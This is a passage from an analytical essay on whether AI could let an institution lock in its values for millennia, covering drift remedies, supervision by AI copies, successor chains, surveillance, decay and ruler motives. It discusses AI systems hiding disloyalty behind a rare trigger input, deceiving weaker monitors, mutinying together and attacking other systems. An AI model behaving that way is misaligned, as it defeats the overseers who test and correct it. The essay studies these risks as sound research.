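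An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its own observations, which remain the same kind of thing whatever physics turns out to be true. But then it could achieve its goal by tampering with those observations. For example, a police system whose goal was to receive no reports of forbidden weapons could stop the reports. For this reason, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines goals over a model of the world that the agent learns as it acts. The designer describes the kinds of object that matter, and the agent finds whatever in its model fits the description. This removes the incentive to tamper with observations, but the description may one day fit nothing, or fit several things that the designer would have wanted to treat differently.

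### What an institution could do about drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that individual AI systems might drift and ask how an institution could remain stable anyway. Their simplest remedy, for systems that need little memory of past events, is to reset them every night to a thoroughly tested state, before any change in their goals has time to build up. A reset system loses everything it learned that day, so this wouldn't work for an investigator who has to follow a case for ten years.

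For long jobs, they suggest using copies with less exposure to the work as supervisors. If an AI researcher spends years on a new technology, copies that know much less about it would check each result before anyone uses it. These supervisors can't tell whether every decision is the best one, but they may be able to recognise and block a disastrous one. They also slow the work down, and if they have to understand an argument fully before they can judge it, it may change them in the same way it changes the researcher.

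Supervisors could check either that each agent still holds the original values or that it is trying to do what a central interpreter would want. For complicated values, the paper favours the central interpreter. An agent loyal to it would ask for instructions when unsure, and different regions would not slowly develop their own versions of the founders' values. However, an error by the interpreter would spread to every agent. Several interpreters could reduce this risk by settling their disagreements before announcing a ruling.

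The interpreter would be the stored original, as in MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution. The institution would send each hard case to a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift and is told only what it needs to know. It could also start many copies, brief them in different ways and let them vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority of nine will misjudge it less than 0.1% of the time. Voting doesn't work directly on open-ended questions, where every copy might give a different answer, but some copies can make proposals and the others can vote on whether those proposals are safe.

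If some argument reliably changes the copies' values, the institution can block it. It could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from the other systems. It could also prohibit philosophical research, or stop technological change altogether so that no new cases arise. An incoherent set of values could then survive because nobody examined it. This is probably the most reliable remedy, but it would sacrifice a great deal. A civilisation that stopped inventing things too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Prohibiting philosophy may also be what keeps different institutions' values distinct, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that institutions that pursued philosophy might all converge on similar behaviour.

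All these measures require a way to tell whether a system is still loyal. Testers could put it through simulated crises, but some situations are easy to recognise and very hard to simulate. For example, a disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors of a particular enormous number, and testers who couldn't factor that number would never trigger the bad behaviour. The paper suggests placing systems under extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read their internal computations. According to the paper, a well-funded institution would more likely than not be able to develop AI transparent enough for this eventually, perhaps by having many AI systems each study a small part of another system.

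The copies might also have moral status. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that doing these things to human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Testing an emulated person could mean running thousands of copies of them, some under great stress or on simulated drugs, and then resetting them all. If AI systems can be harmed too, the institution might be a moral catastrophe even if the values it protects are good. The paper replies that very different minds might not be harmed by the same treatment, and that an unscrupulous ruler wouldn't care. The second reply is enough to show lock-in is feasible, but it also suggests that some values are easier to lock in than others, since a ruler who cares nothing for artificial minds can use every remedy, while an institution founded to protect all minds might have to violate its own constitution to enforce it.

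### A mind the constitution never mentioned

Suppose a constitution says that the state may not kill a person. Its founders had human beings in mind, and perhaps emulations of them. Four hundred years later, engineers build a mind that splits into a thousand strands every morning and merges again every evening, keeping only some of each strand's memories. If a police system switches off one strand at noon, has it killed a person?

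The police system has no precedent for this case, so it leaves the strand running and refers the case to the central interpreter. The institution starts a hundred fresh copies of the original mind, none of which has heard of a case like this. Half learn about the engineering and then hear the strands describe their experience, and the other half do so in the opposite order. Some also comment on whether the briefings are fair.

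In one possible outcome, 96 of the hundred copies conclude that the merged mind is a person but a single strand is not, and the order of the briefing makes no difference. Another copy, given only a short, accurate summary, finds the conclusion odd but acceptable. This looks like interpretation, because the founders never considered the question but their values were detailed enough to answer it.

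In another outcome, most of the copies that learned about the engineering first say that a strand isn't a person, while most of those that heard from the strands first say that it is. The copies agree that the order shouldn't matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list such a split as a sign of drift, although it may be more accurate to say that the stored values contain no answer. A vote would still produce a ruling, but it would add something to the constitution that its writers did not put there. The institution could be cautious and protect every strand, or forbid anyone to build such minds, but either choice would affect what the society becomes.

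In the third possibility, studying the strands convinces all hundred copies that there are no separate persons, and that killing a human being is therefore no worse than switching off a strand. A fresh copy hears a fair summary of this and is appalled, because the clause was meant to protect human beings. The scheme counts this as drift, and the institution rejects the conclusion.

So interpretation ends roughly where the original mind would be confident that its successors had broken a rule it never wanted broken. But that judgment depends on the summary it gets. A short account can make almost any good decision sound terrible if it leaves out the reasons, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the less-informed copy would need a very high bar for objecting. The institution can't learn anything if the bar is too low, but if it is too high, the original has no real veto and the values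 can move a long way without anyone objecting.

The test also can't distinguish corruption from moral progress. Many of the American framers owned slaves. If fresh copies of them learned that a later generation had abolished slavery without compensating the owners, they might well call the change drift. A ruler who only wants his values to last can accept this, but a founder who hopes to preserve justice would also preserve his own mistakes about it.

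### Flaws that every copy shares

Because the hundred copies were all the same mind, briefing them in different ways can reveal errors that depend on what they hear first, but not errors they make every time.

Suppose the institution's goal is to create as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems produces an argument that a certain simple circuit feels intense joy. The argument is wrong, but every copy finds it convincing, in every order, because this design of mind has a weakness in how it reasons about experience. Even the fresh copy that hears only the summary is convinced. The institution then spends the next million years building circuits that feel nothing, while passing every check that its values are intact. More copies don't help because they all have the same weakness, which is the shared fault from the redundancy calculation.

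A stricter institution could prohibit this kind of reasoning. Most of its AI systems would do narrow practical jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling ethics. The institution probably could not enforce this ban consistently, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions, such as whether a patient remains the same person after a treatment replaces damaged brain tissue. A filter would also have to recognise dangerous arguments that nobody had thought of yet. The institution could fix a more specific goal in advance, such as building one exact type of circuit, but the founders may have been wrong about that circuit.

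A better reply is to use judges with different designs. A panel of emulated humans and several unrelated types of AI would be less likely to share a flaw, so its members could catch more of one another's errors. But they would also understand the founders' values slightly differently, so they would disagree more often in hard cases. The institution would then have to decide which of them was right, and interpretation might become more like politics. Some mixture of similar and different judges is probably best, but no mixture removes both shared flaws and disagreement. An institution that wanted the truth might also do well by allowing plenty of time and welcoming criticism, but a ruler who has forbidden criticism can't use that remedy.

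### Do values form a separate module?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. People change theirs within a lifetime. Software can also last forever, but programmers keep changing what it does. He says some people imagine AGI will have a special "value modularity" that keeps its goals separate from everything else, but that there are many good reasons to doubt it.

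If an AI system kept its values in a module that learning never altered, an institution could preserve them mainly by protecting that module with error correction, and would have little need to reset or supervise the system. This wouldn't work if values are spread throughout the system, because there would be no separate module to protect.

Shard theory, an informal account of how values might be spread out, describes them as many small learned drives, or shards. In *ricraz's shortform*, ricraz argues that simple heuristics and full agents lie on a continuum. Low-level heuristics can combine into something that pursues goals of its own, as when ordinary concern for other people develops into a strict utilitarian outlook. If that is right, a mind could start without a value module and gradually acquire something like one. Its values might end up more stable, but combining them would itself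 be a large change. A ruler would therefore need to know that this process had finished before storing the mind.

Hanson's examples don't settle the question. Firms and nations change partly because new people join and old members leave, but an institution staffed by copies could avoid that turnover. Software changes mostly because people rewrite it for new purposes. A ruler could forbid that, though the old program might then no longer suit a changed world. Hanson's point about individuals seems stronger, since people change their minds even when nobody replaces or rewrites them. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't assume a value module, and they designed most of their remedies for minds without one. Hanson's doubts therefore don't refute the scheme, but if he is right, the institution will have to keep working to hold its values stable.

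### Binding the next generation

An institution that wants to keep improving its technology will eventually replace its AI systems with new designs. It can't reset a new design to an earlier trusted state, because none exists, so somebody has to transfer the values from one generation to the next.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this problem while asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. One possibility is to build AI systems that always refuse to help with such an attack, but these systems might still help develop a successor that doesn't refuse. They suggest requiring each system to work on a successor only if that successor will also refuse and follow the same rule about its own successors. If this worked every time, every successor would refuse to help with such an attack.

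They expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers can't yet reliably steer the behaviour of a single system, let alone a long series of them. The arithmetic supports their caution. An institution that introduces a new generation of systems every ten years will go through a hundred generations in a thousand years. For the values to have an even chance of surviving all of these transfers, each transfer must have a 99.3% chance of success. With a new generation every year, each must have a 99.93% chance.

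The older systems would also have to judge newer ones that might be more capable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each generation only slightly more capable than the last, and using many older systems with more computing time to check each decision of a new one. This might work, but nobody knows whether many weaker systems can reliably catch a stronger one that is trying to deceive them. A dominant institution might be able to avoid the problem by never upgrading.

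Patell and Guest also point out that such a rule would suppress people's ability to correct an AI system's goals after building it, which many safety researchers want to keep. Later officials who can correct the systems can also change the founders' values, but if nobody can correct them, any mistake in the first generation is passed on to all the others. A founder who was very sure of his engineers might accept the second risk, but he would have to do so before seeing how the systems behaved over centuries. The same technique could preserve malicious principles as easily as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

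### How much alignment the scheme needs

AI can lock in values only if the first generation of AI systems has the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say the alignment problem is still unsolved, but argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align systems far more intelligent than people. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years studying how each one works. The systems' values also needn't match the founders' exactly. An AI enforcing a weapons ban might decide a few borderline cases differently from its makers and still stop every serious violation.

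These arguments work well for an institution that has already won, but less well for one that is still competing. If a lead of a few months decides the contest, the leader will be under pressure to use its most capable systems before anyone has spent years studying them. By the time the institution can work slowly and carefully, its army and its research may already depend on AI that it built in a hurry, and it could replace those systems with safer ones only if they didn't resist. Rulers also have to worry about their own staff because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

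A leader with a long lead could slow down and avoid most of this, but one who won narrowly probably couldn't. The conditions that make it easiest for a single actor to take control therefore differ from those that make its AI systems easiest to trust. This seems a more serious problem for lock-in by a single actor than for lock-in through an institution that most of the world's powers agree to build together.

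Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though faithfulness is the least certain part of their argument. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to give up economic growth and technological progress, because its AI systems would have very little new to learn. A ruler who also wants new technology, or wants to settle other planets, would have to depend on the less certain remedies.

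## Theory: could a dominant institution keep power, or would it decay?

Even if its AI systems stay loyal, a dominant institution could still fall for other reasons, such as losing a war. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have made sovereign states unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological change, and internal rebellion. They argue that AGI could remove all four. They don't claim that the list is complete, and it leaves out slow decay from within, a danger that Robin Hanson has raised about world government.

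### The four usual causes of collapse

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns during its long isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. None of this could happen to a state that had no outsiders. This argument assumes that somebody already rules the world, and AGI helps only by making that easier to achieve. There has never been a world government, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the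 future.

Ageing makes lock-in harder because successors disagree with the people they replace. AI-driven medical research might stop humans from ageing, and AI systems don't age. But a ruler who never aged, whether human or AI, could still change their views, so value drift would remain a problem. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age kills them, while the few regimes that outlive a founder tend to change direction when he dies.

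New technologies often reward some values more than others. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such shocks would stop at technological maturity, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think they could stop mattering much sooner. A new technology can put a different faction in charge only if the factions start out fairly equal, and no invention is likely to let a powerless group overtake a dominant institution. They also expect AI systems to be limited much less by their values than people are. People who despise commerce tend to be bad at it, but an AI system that despised it could still trade well whenever trade served its goals. If that is wrong, and some values make AI systems much more effective, an institution might have to change its values to keep its lead.

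Rebels can win by defeating the army, or because the army and police join them or stand aside. An army of AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not join the rebels or stand aside, and it could not lose if its advantage in weapons and numbers were large enough.

These four arguments depend on two assumptions. Foreign intervention and technological change stop mattering if one party is far ahead of everyone else, and ageing and rebellion stop mattering if that party's AI systems stay faithful. This makes the case more fragile than four independent arguments would be, since unfaithful AI systems would bring back both succession struggles and mutinies.

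### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Automation would affect rebellion most, because every ruler so far has depended on other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament. The special forces refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) treats this dependence as the basis of the modern state. (The post launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but the views are Dean Ball's own.) A government needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out its decisions, and taxpayers to fund both. Soldiers can disobey, officials can stall, and workers can strike or refuse to pay taxes, so rulers have had to bargain for their support. Ball thinks AI may end the need for this bargain. Autonomous weapons could use force at home and abroad, software could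 do most of the bureaucracy's work, and the state could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxes on wages. Elections might continue but have very little effect, since a parliament that voted to dismiss the ruler would still need someone to remove him.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also worries about armies without soldiers. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026). UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* calls a swarm of "millions or billions" of automated armed drones one of the essay's more troubling ideas. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that there may be too few "fingers on the button".

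A coup that needs many people's help is much more likely to meet resistance than one that needs only a few. Suppose each person needed has an independent 10% chance of refusing or warning others. The chance that nobody does is 73% if the plot needs three people, and about half of one percent if it needs fifty. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs three engineers instead of fifty officers still gives far fewer people a chance to object.

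A ruler would get this freedom only once machines did nearly all of the essential work. If drones need human mechanics, the mechanics keep some power, and so do the technicians a chip factory needs, especially if the factory is abroad. AGI that can do every task would eventually remove these dependencies, but robots and factories take time to build, and people would still have leverage in the meantime. The people who train and maintain the AI systems would probably keep it longest. The ruler might no longer have to please a million soldiers, but would need to be very careful about those few engineers, because they might be able to change whom the machines obey.

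The machines might also mutiny. Ball cites the recent Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, as evidence that agents can go beyond their tasks and build on one another's discoveries. Some units often stay loyal when a human army mutinies, but copies of a single AI system might all rebel at once.

### A population that approves of its rulers

MacAskill goes further in his Forethought essay. He thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support it, unlike in the dystopias people usually imagine, such as *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly dislikes the regime. They would support it because somebody would have designed them to. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and it might eventually be possible to choose the preferences of human children too. Such a dictatorship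 wouldn't need secret police, because the ruler would know for certain that the subjects would never rebel.

That certainty requires the designed preferences to stay fixed for as long as the regime lasts, which depends on the same unproven ability to prevent drift. The people already alive when the ruler takes over would not have designed preferences, so he would have to repress or persuade them for at least a lifetime. If medicine ended ageing for everyone, they would never die out, so a ruler who wanted a population made up only of people designed to support him would have a reason to keep immortality for himself.

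Whether values stay fixed also depends on what the population is designed to approve of. People designed to admire a particular ruler would presumably follow him if he changed his mind, so he would stay in power but his original values would not stay in place. If they were designed to love a constitution instead, they might defend it even if the ruler who wrote it tried to change it.

The same technology could lock in values without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work similarly. If each generation could give its children its own moral views, that source of change would disappear, even if nobody meant to stop it.

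### Surveillance and the risk of a single hack

A ruler who can't redesign people could still use AI to watch them. In 2022, renting eight high-end AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that eight such chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. One for each of the world's eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's annual output. For this to fall to 1% of present output, computing would have to become about 640 times cheaper. Its price has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take 11 to 36 years, or less if AGI made the world much richer.

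Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It could probably let people say what they liked, since opinions are no threat to a government that doesn't depend on its subjects. But it might have to suppress arguments that could corrupt its own AI systems. It might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because its systems may not understand what a more capable AI is doing.

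They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. They concede that some hacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power but not in a decentralised world. If every country runs a different system, a flaw in one system disables only one country, whereas the same flaw would disable a whole world state that ran copies of that system everywhere. Backups protect well against an attacker who only deletes things, but much less well against one who takes control of the army and uses it to find and destroy the backups. Several unrelated systems would be safer, but they would bring back the disagreements over interpretation.

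The threat could come from anyone with enough skill, including a disloyal AI system, and not only from an enemy state. The institution's defences would therefore have to hold every year for as long as it wanted to rule. This seems the most serious gap in the argument that a dominant institution could defend itself, and it is hard to quantify.

### Disasters, distance and aliens

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord puts the risk that they cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, a civilisation like today's would have a 99.9% chance of surviving natural disasters for a thousand years and a 37% chance of surviving them for a million.

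A civilisation run by AI should be better at surviving catastrophes. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, though an institution whose goal was to protect human beings would also have to store food. Digital minds can't catch diseases, and error correction would make it very unlikely that a harmless program mutated into a computer virus. The ageing sun will end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, which matters for plans that span trillions of years but not thousands.

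Space is harder to control because people could escape into it. A group that escaped could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten the institution. The institution would therefore have to stop every unauthorised departure or claim everything within reach first. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. An hour's output divided among 100 billion craft gives each about 2% of the energy that humanity now uses in a year. Launching a craft with that much energy would be hard to hide, though a slower one would need much less.

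The institution's own settlements would also be harder to govern than a planet. If a settlement 50 light years away rebelled, the news would take 50 years to arrive and any response would take at least another 50, so the rebels would have a century to prepare. If a thousand settlements each have a 0.1% chance of abandoning the founder's values in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Officials so far apart also couldn't refer hard cases to a central interpreter, so each settlement would need its own stored copy of the original mind.

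Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is compatible with lock-in. If every expedition starts with stable values, each settlement will keep them without outside control, and the founders can specify in advance how two settlements should resolve any differences when they meet. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could also stay within a few neighbouring systems, where communication delays would be a few years. However, if one settlement did drift, the others might be unable to retake it. Star systems that are easy to defend would protect them from the drifted settlement, but would also protect it from them. The institution would then have lost its monopoly, although its values would survive almost everywhere else.

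Aliens are the only rivals that a dominant institution couldn't have suppressed in advance, and they might be stronger at first contact. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects any power that rules Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever" is not really at issue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that first contact is probably billions of years away. The prospect of such competition is a good reason not to claim that a regime could last for trillions of years, but it doesn't affect whether one could last for ten thousand.

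### A frozen balance of power

Values might also become fixed even if no single actor became dominant. If defence dominance lasted, even fairly weak powers could keep what they had, and territory would stop changing hands through conquest. So far, defence dominance has always been temporary. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found new ways to overcome them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives an older example. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, could go on hunting and gathering until navigation improved, because farming societies had no ships that could reach them. For the advantage to be permanent, defence would still have to take fewer resources than attack at technological maturity.

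The distances between stars might provide such an advantage. Whoever first received a star system could then keep it indefinitely, so how star systems were allocated would matter enormously. A finders-keepers rule would favor whichever group was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favor the richest.

AI-enforced treaties could keep a balance of power fixed even where attacking is easy. Ordinary treaties have a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide a disputed province accordingly instead of fighting. The stronger country now has more resources, and nothing stops it from trying to take the rest later. If the weaker country expects this, it may prefer to fight immediately. MacAskill's solution is for both countries to align all their military and police AI with the treaty, so that neither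 has an army that would help to break it. Both would gain by avoiding war, but they would first need to understand each other's AI systems well enough to verify that those systems would uphold the treaty.

Assadi, who calls similar machines "treaty bots", gives a reason to doubt that rivals could build one together. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked entrants for nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much of the data the software analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Two enemies would have good reason to fear a similar trick in a system that controlled both their armies.

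If defence were easier than attack, each power could fix its own values only inside its own borders. A treaty would instead fix a compromise, perhaps one that none of its signatories much liked.

### A future that nobody chose

Competition may decide the future, rather than anyone's values, if no world government, treaty or defensive advantage restrains it. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they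 could have chosen.

Something similar could happen to digital minds. If companies could copy and modify their AI workers and kept whichever versions got the most done, the versions left after many rounds might care about little except work. Nick Bostrom has raised the extreme possibility that they would lose consciousness if it didn't help them compete economically. In space, groups that used all their resources to reproduce and claim territory might gradually outnumber groups that used some for other things.

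Competitive pressure may still act on the modern world, even though many inefficient customs survive. Assadi suspects that they survive because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. A practice best suited to one level of technology has no time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. The end of invention could therefore make a dominant institution more secure, because no new technology could upset it. Under open competition, however, it would give selection time to remove every value that put its holders at a disadvantage.

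Assadi turns this into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of those. With illustrative values of 50%, 60% and 70%, the bound is 21%. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be below about 22% for the bound to fall under 1%. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI, and that competition always wins when none of the three conditions holds. The last assumption seems a little strong, but it is hard to say what else would stop competition.

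A world government would limit competition only while it lasted. Assadi observes that a government that broke up after a million years would have covered only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Hanson fears that any central power strong enough to limit competition between societies could lock in values much faster than competition would.

### Why complex systems decay

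In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson asks whether a world government would get worse with age. In his theory, people usually respond to changing circumstances with the easiest adjustment that works, which often connects parts of a system that used to be separate. The next change has to account for those connections, so it takes more effort. Eventually, most changes take more effort than they are worth, and the system stops adapting.

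A system that becomes twice as entangled can become far more than twice as hard to reform. Suppose that each change to one part of a system forces *k* further changes elsewhere, on average, and that each of those forces *k* more. One planned change then leads to 1/(1 − *k*) changes in total, including the original. That is two changes if *k* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99, while at *k* = 1 no change can ever be finished.

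Software is Hanson's clearest example of decay. As programmers add features and adapt programs to new hardware and customers, parts that were once independent come to rely on one another. Reorganising the code can make it more flexible for a time, but programmers almost always end up throwing large systems away and writing new ones. Laws seem to become more complicated and harder to change in the same way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his officials simplify the legal code, and Napoleon later adapted it and spread it across Europe. Firms seem to die at about the same rate whatever their age, but older ones grow more slowly. Empires have repeatedly risen and fallen.

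Hanson contrasts these with systems that renew themselves. Animals age and die, but life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations. Firms slow down, but an industry with many different firms continues to improve. In both cases, renewal comes from new organisms or firms replacing old ones. Innovation falls when a few firms dominate an industry or when strict regulation is coordinated across the world, which he thinks has happened to nuclear power. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson adds that without outside threats, politicians would be freer to fight among themselves, seek favours and suppress dissent. He presents this as a neglected risk, not a prediction, and asks whether a very simple government with few connections between its parts might avoid it.

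### Poverty or collapse?

Decay can end a regime, or it can leave the regime in place but poor, slow and unable to reform. Only the first outcome is a problem for a ruler whose sole aim is to make his values last. Hanson's evidence is much stronger for poverty than for collapse.

Old firms apparently don't die at a higher rate than young ones, as they should if decay killed firms, even though competitors are waiting to take their customers. This average could hide some decay, since weak firms may die early and leave only unusually strong ones to grow old. The finding also counts against MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, because firms don't seem to get safer with age either. Old software generally keeps running, at growing expense, until its owners install something better. The empires did collapse, and Hanson later added a supporting study of ageing premodern states by Marten Scheffer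 and colleagues. But those states had neighbours and depended on human soldiers and taxpayers, so it isn't clear how much of their fall came from decay alone.

Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that a world regime "could economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". He thinks stagnation might even make the regime more stable, since "avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule against only the dangerous changes. Even a regime with rivals can survive a weak economy. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet the North remains influential because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. MacAskill also counts the lack of outside competition as a reason for institutions to persist. He and Hanson may both be right, because removing competitors removes both the pressure to improve and the main penalty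 for not improving.

An impoverished regime could still collapse if it lost so much capacity that it could no longer control its subjects. For example, it might start with a thousand times the strength it needs to defeat any rebellion, but lose a fixed share of that strength every year until it could no longer defeat one.

| Strength lost per year | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Years until the thousandfold margin is gone |
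|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 6,900 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | about 1,400 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | about 690 |

Even slow decay would therefore matter over millennia if potential rebels stayed as strong as they were at the start. But they might weaken too, and a regime that kept its subjects as poor and disorganised as itself could decay for a very long time without losing control of them. A hacker, however, may need only one unrepaired flaw, and an institution that finds every change difficult will be slow to repair its flaws.

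The best reply to Hanson is that a digital institution could restore an earlier version of itself. It would have to restore more than individual AI systems, because much of the decay is in the connections between laws, offices, factories and programs. It could store plans for all of these as well, build a new administration beside the old one, test it, and then transfer power, much as new firms replace old ones in an industry. Faithful AI systems would not resist losing their positions, as human officials probably would. A regime that lost 0.5% of its strength a year and restored itself fully every century would never fall below about 61% of its original strength.

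But restoring an old version also discards whatever the institution has learned since. A system designed for the founder's time might not work with the machines, settlements or population of five centuries later, and adapting it would start the entanglement again. Software and laws decay largely because people keep altering them to suit new circumstances, so a ruler who stopped invention and growth would remove much of the cause of decay and could keep using the same stored plans. Hanson's theory is therefore a stronger objection to a regime that wants to keep developing, or to spread through space, than to one that accepts stagnation.

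## Theory: would a ruler choose to fix its values?

A regime has the best chance of keeping its values for millennia if it gives up growth, invention and most open-ended argument. Someone would have to choose this, and a ruler with the power to do so may have good reasons not to.

### Reasons to bind the future

Ideology is the most familiar motive for fixing values. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years after Mary I had burned Protestants at the stake. These cases show that rulers suppress rival beliefs when they can. They are weaker evidence that rulers would restrict their own future choices, since neither Innocent nor Elizabeth gave up the power to change policy.

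Fear of rivals can lead people with almost any values to lock them in. If a liberal and a fascist both leave the future open, each accepts some chance that the other's side will win it. MacAskill suggests that each might think it morally reckless not to lock in their values.

Self-interest used to give rulers little reason to care about the distant future, but a ruler who expected to live for 10,000 years would want to secure that whole period. *AGI and Lock-in* adds a selfish motive that doesn't depend on a long life. If AI made technological and political change fifty times faster, a ruler would face fifty years' worth of coups, wars and inventions every year. The ruler would then need far more stable institutions than any that exist now just to survive to old age. Once those institutions were built, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

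People with no wish to rule might still want a few things to be permanent. Most groups would agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could bring down civilisation. People unsure what the future should look like might want lasting protections so that later generations can debate it. After AGI, society might be rich enough to afford such protections while everyone still lived in luxury.

### Reasons to wait

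Doubt is probably the best reason to leave things open. Suppose a ruler is 90% sure that his creed is right, and that a century of free debate would have a 50% chance of exposing the error if it is wrong. Debate would then raise his chance of ending up with the right creed from 90% to 95%. But he might lose power during that century, and the wrong creed might win. If the risk of this is above about 5%, he does better to fix his creed now. If he is 99% sure of the creed, debate adds only half a percentage point, and a risk of about 0.5% is enough to make waiting a mistake. (This assumes that debate would never talk him out of a correct creed.)

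Certainty and insecurity both give a ruler reason to fix its values quickly. A dominant institution with no serious rivals can wait, but one that has only just won power and isn't sure of keeping it has the strongest reason to act at once, even though it has had the least time to think.

Curiosity or boredom could also lead a ruler to reject permanence. With thousands of years ahead of him, he might want to see what a different society would be like, or grow tired of one that never changed. He might also want to leave his successors free, as many parents want their children to make their own choices. But, as Karnofsky argued about whole societies, these motives would have to prevail every year to prevent lock-in, because the ruler would need to choose permanence only once.

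### Rules, procedures and personal power

Imagine a world ruler who believes that nobody should ever alter the genes of a human embryo. He could do three things about it.

- He could fix the rule, by building AI police who will enforce the ban forever, whatever he or anyone else later thinks.
- He could fix a procedure, by building AI police who will enforce whatever an elected assembly decides about embryos.
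- He could keep personal power, by building AI police who obey him, and ban the practice for as long as he disapproves of it.

Three hundred years later, the ban is certain to be in force only if he fixed the rule and his police stayed faithful. The assembly may have repealed it after forty years. The ruler himself may have changed his mind after meeting a family whose child died of an inherited disease. All three choices can last and shape history, but only a fixed rule gives stable values in the strict sense.

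Rules and procedures are less distinct than this suggests. A procedure embodies some values, such as the belief that elected assemblies should decide, and it can be narrow enough to settle the outcome in advance. For example, an assembly open only to members of one church would probably never legalise blasphemy. Under the uncertainty definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a fixed procedure locks in values to the extent that a well-informed observer could predict its results.

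A procedure can also leave nearly all future values open. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. This would settle who decides and how often, but very little about what the models will value in twenty years.

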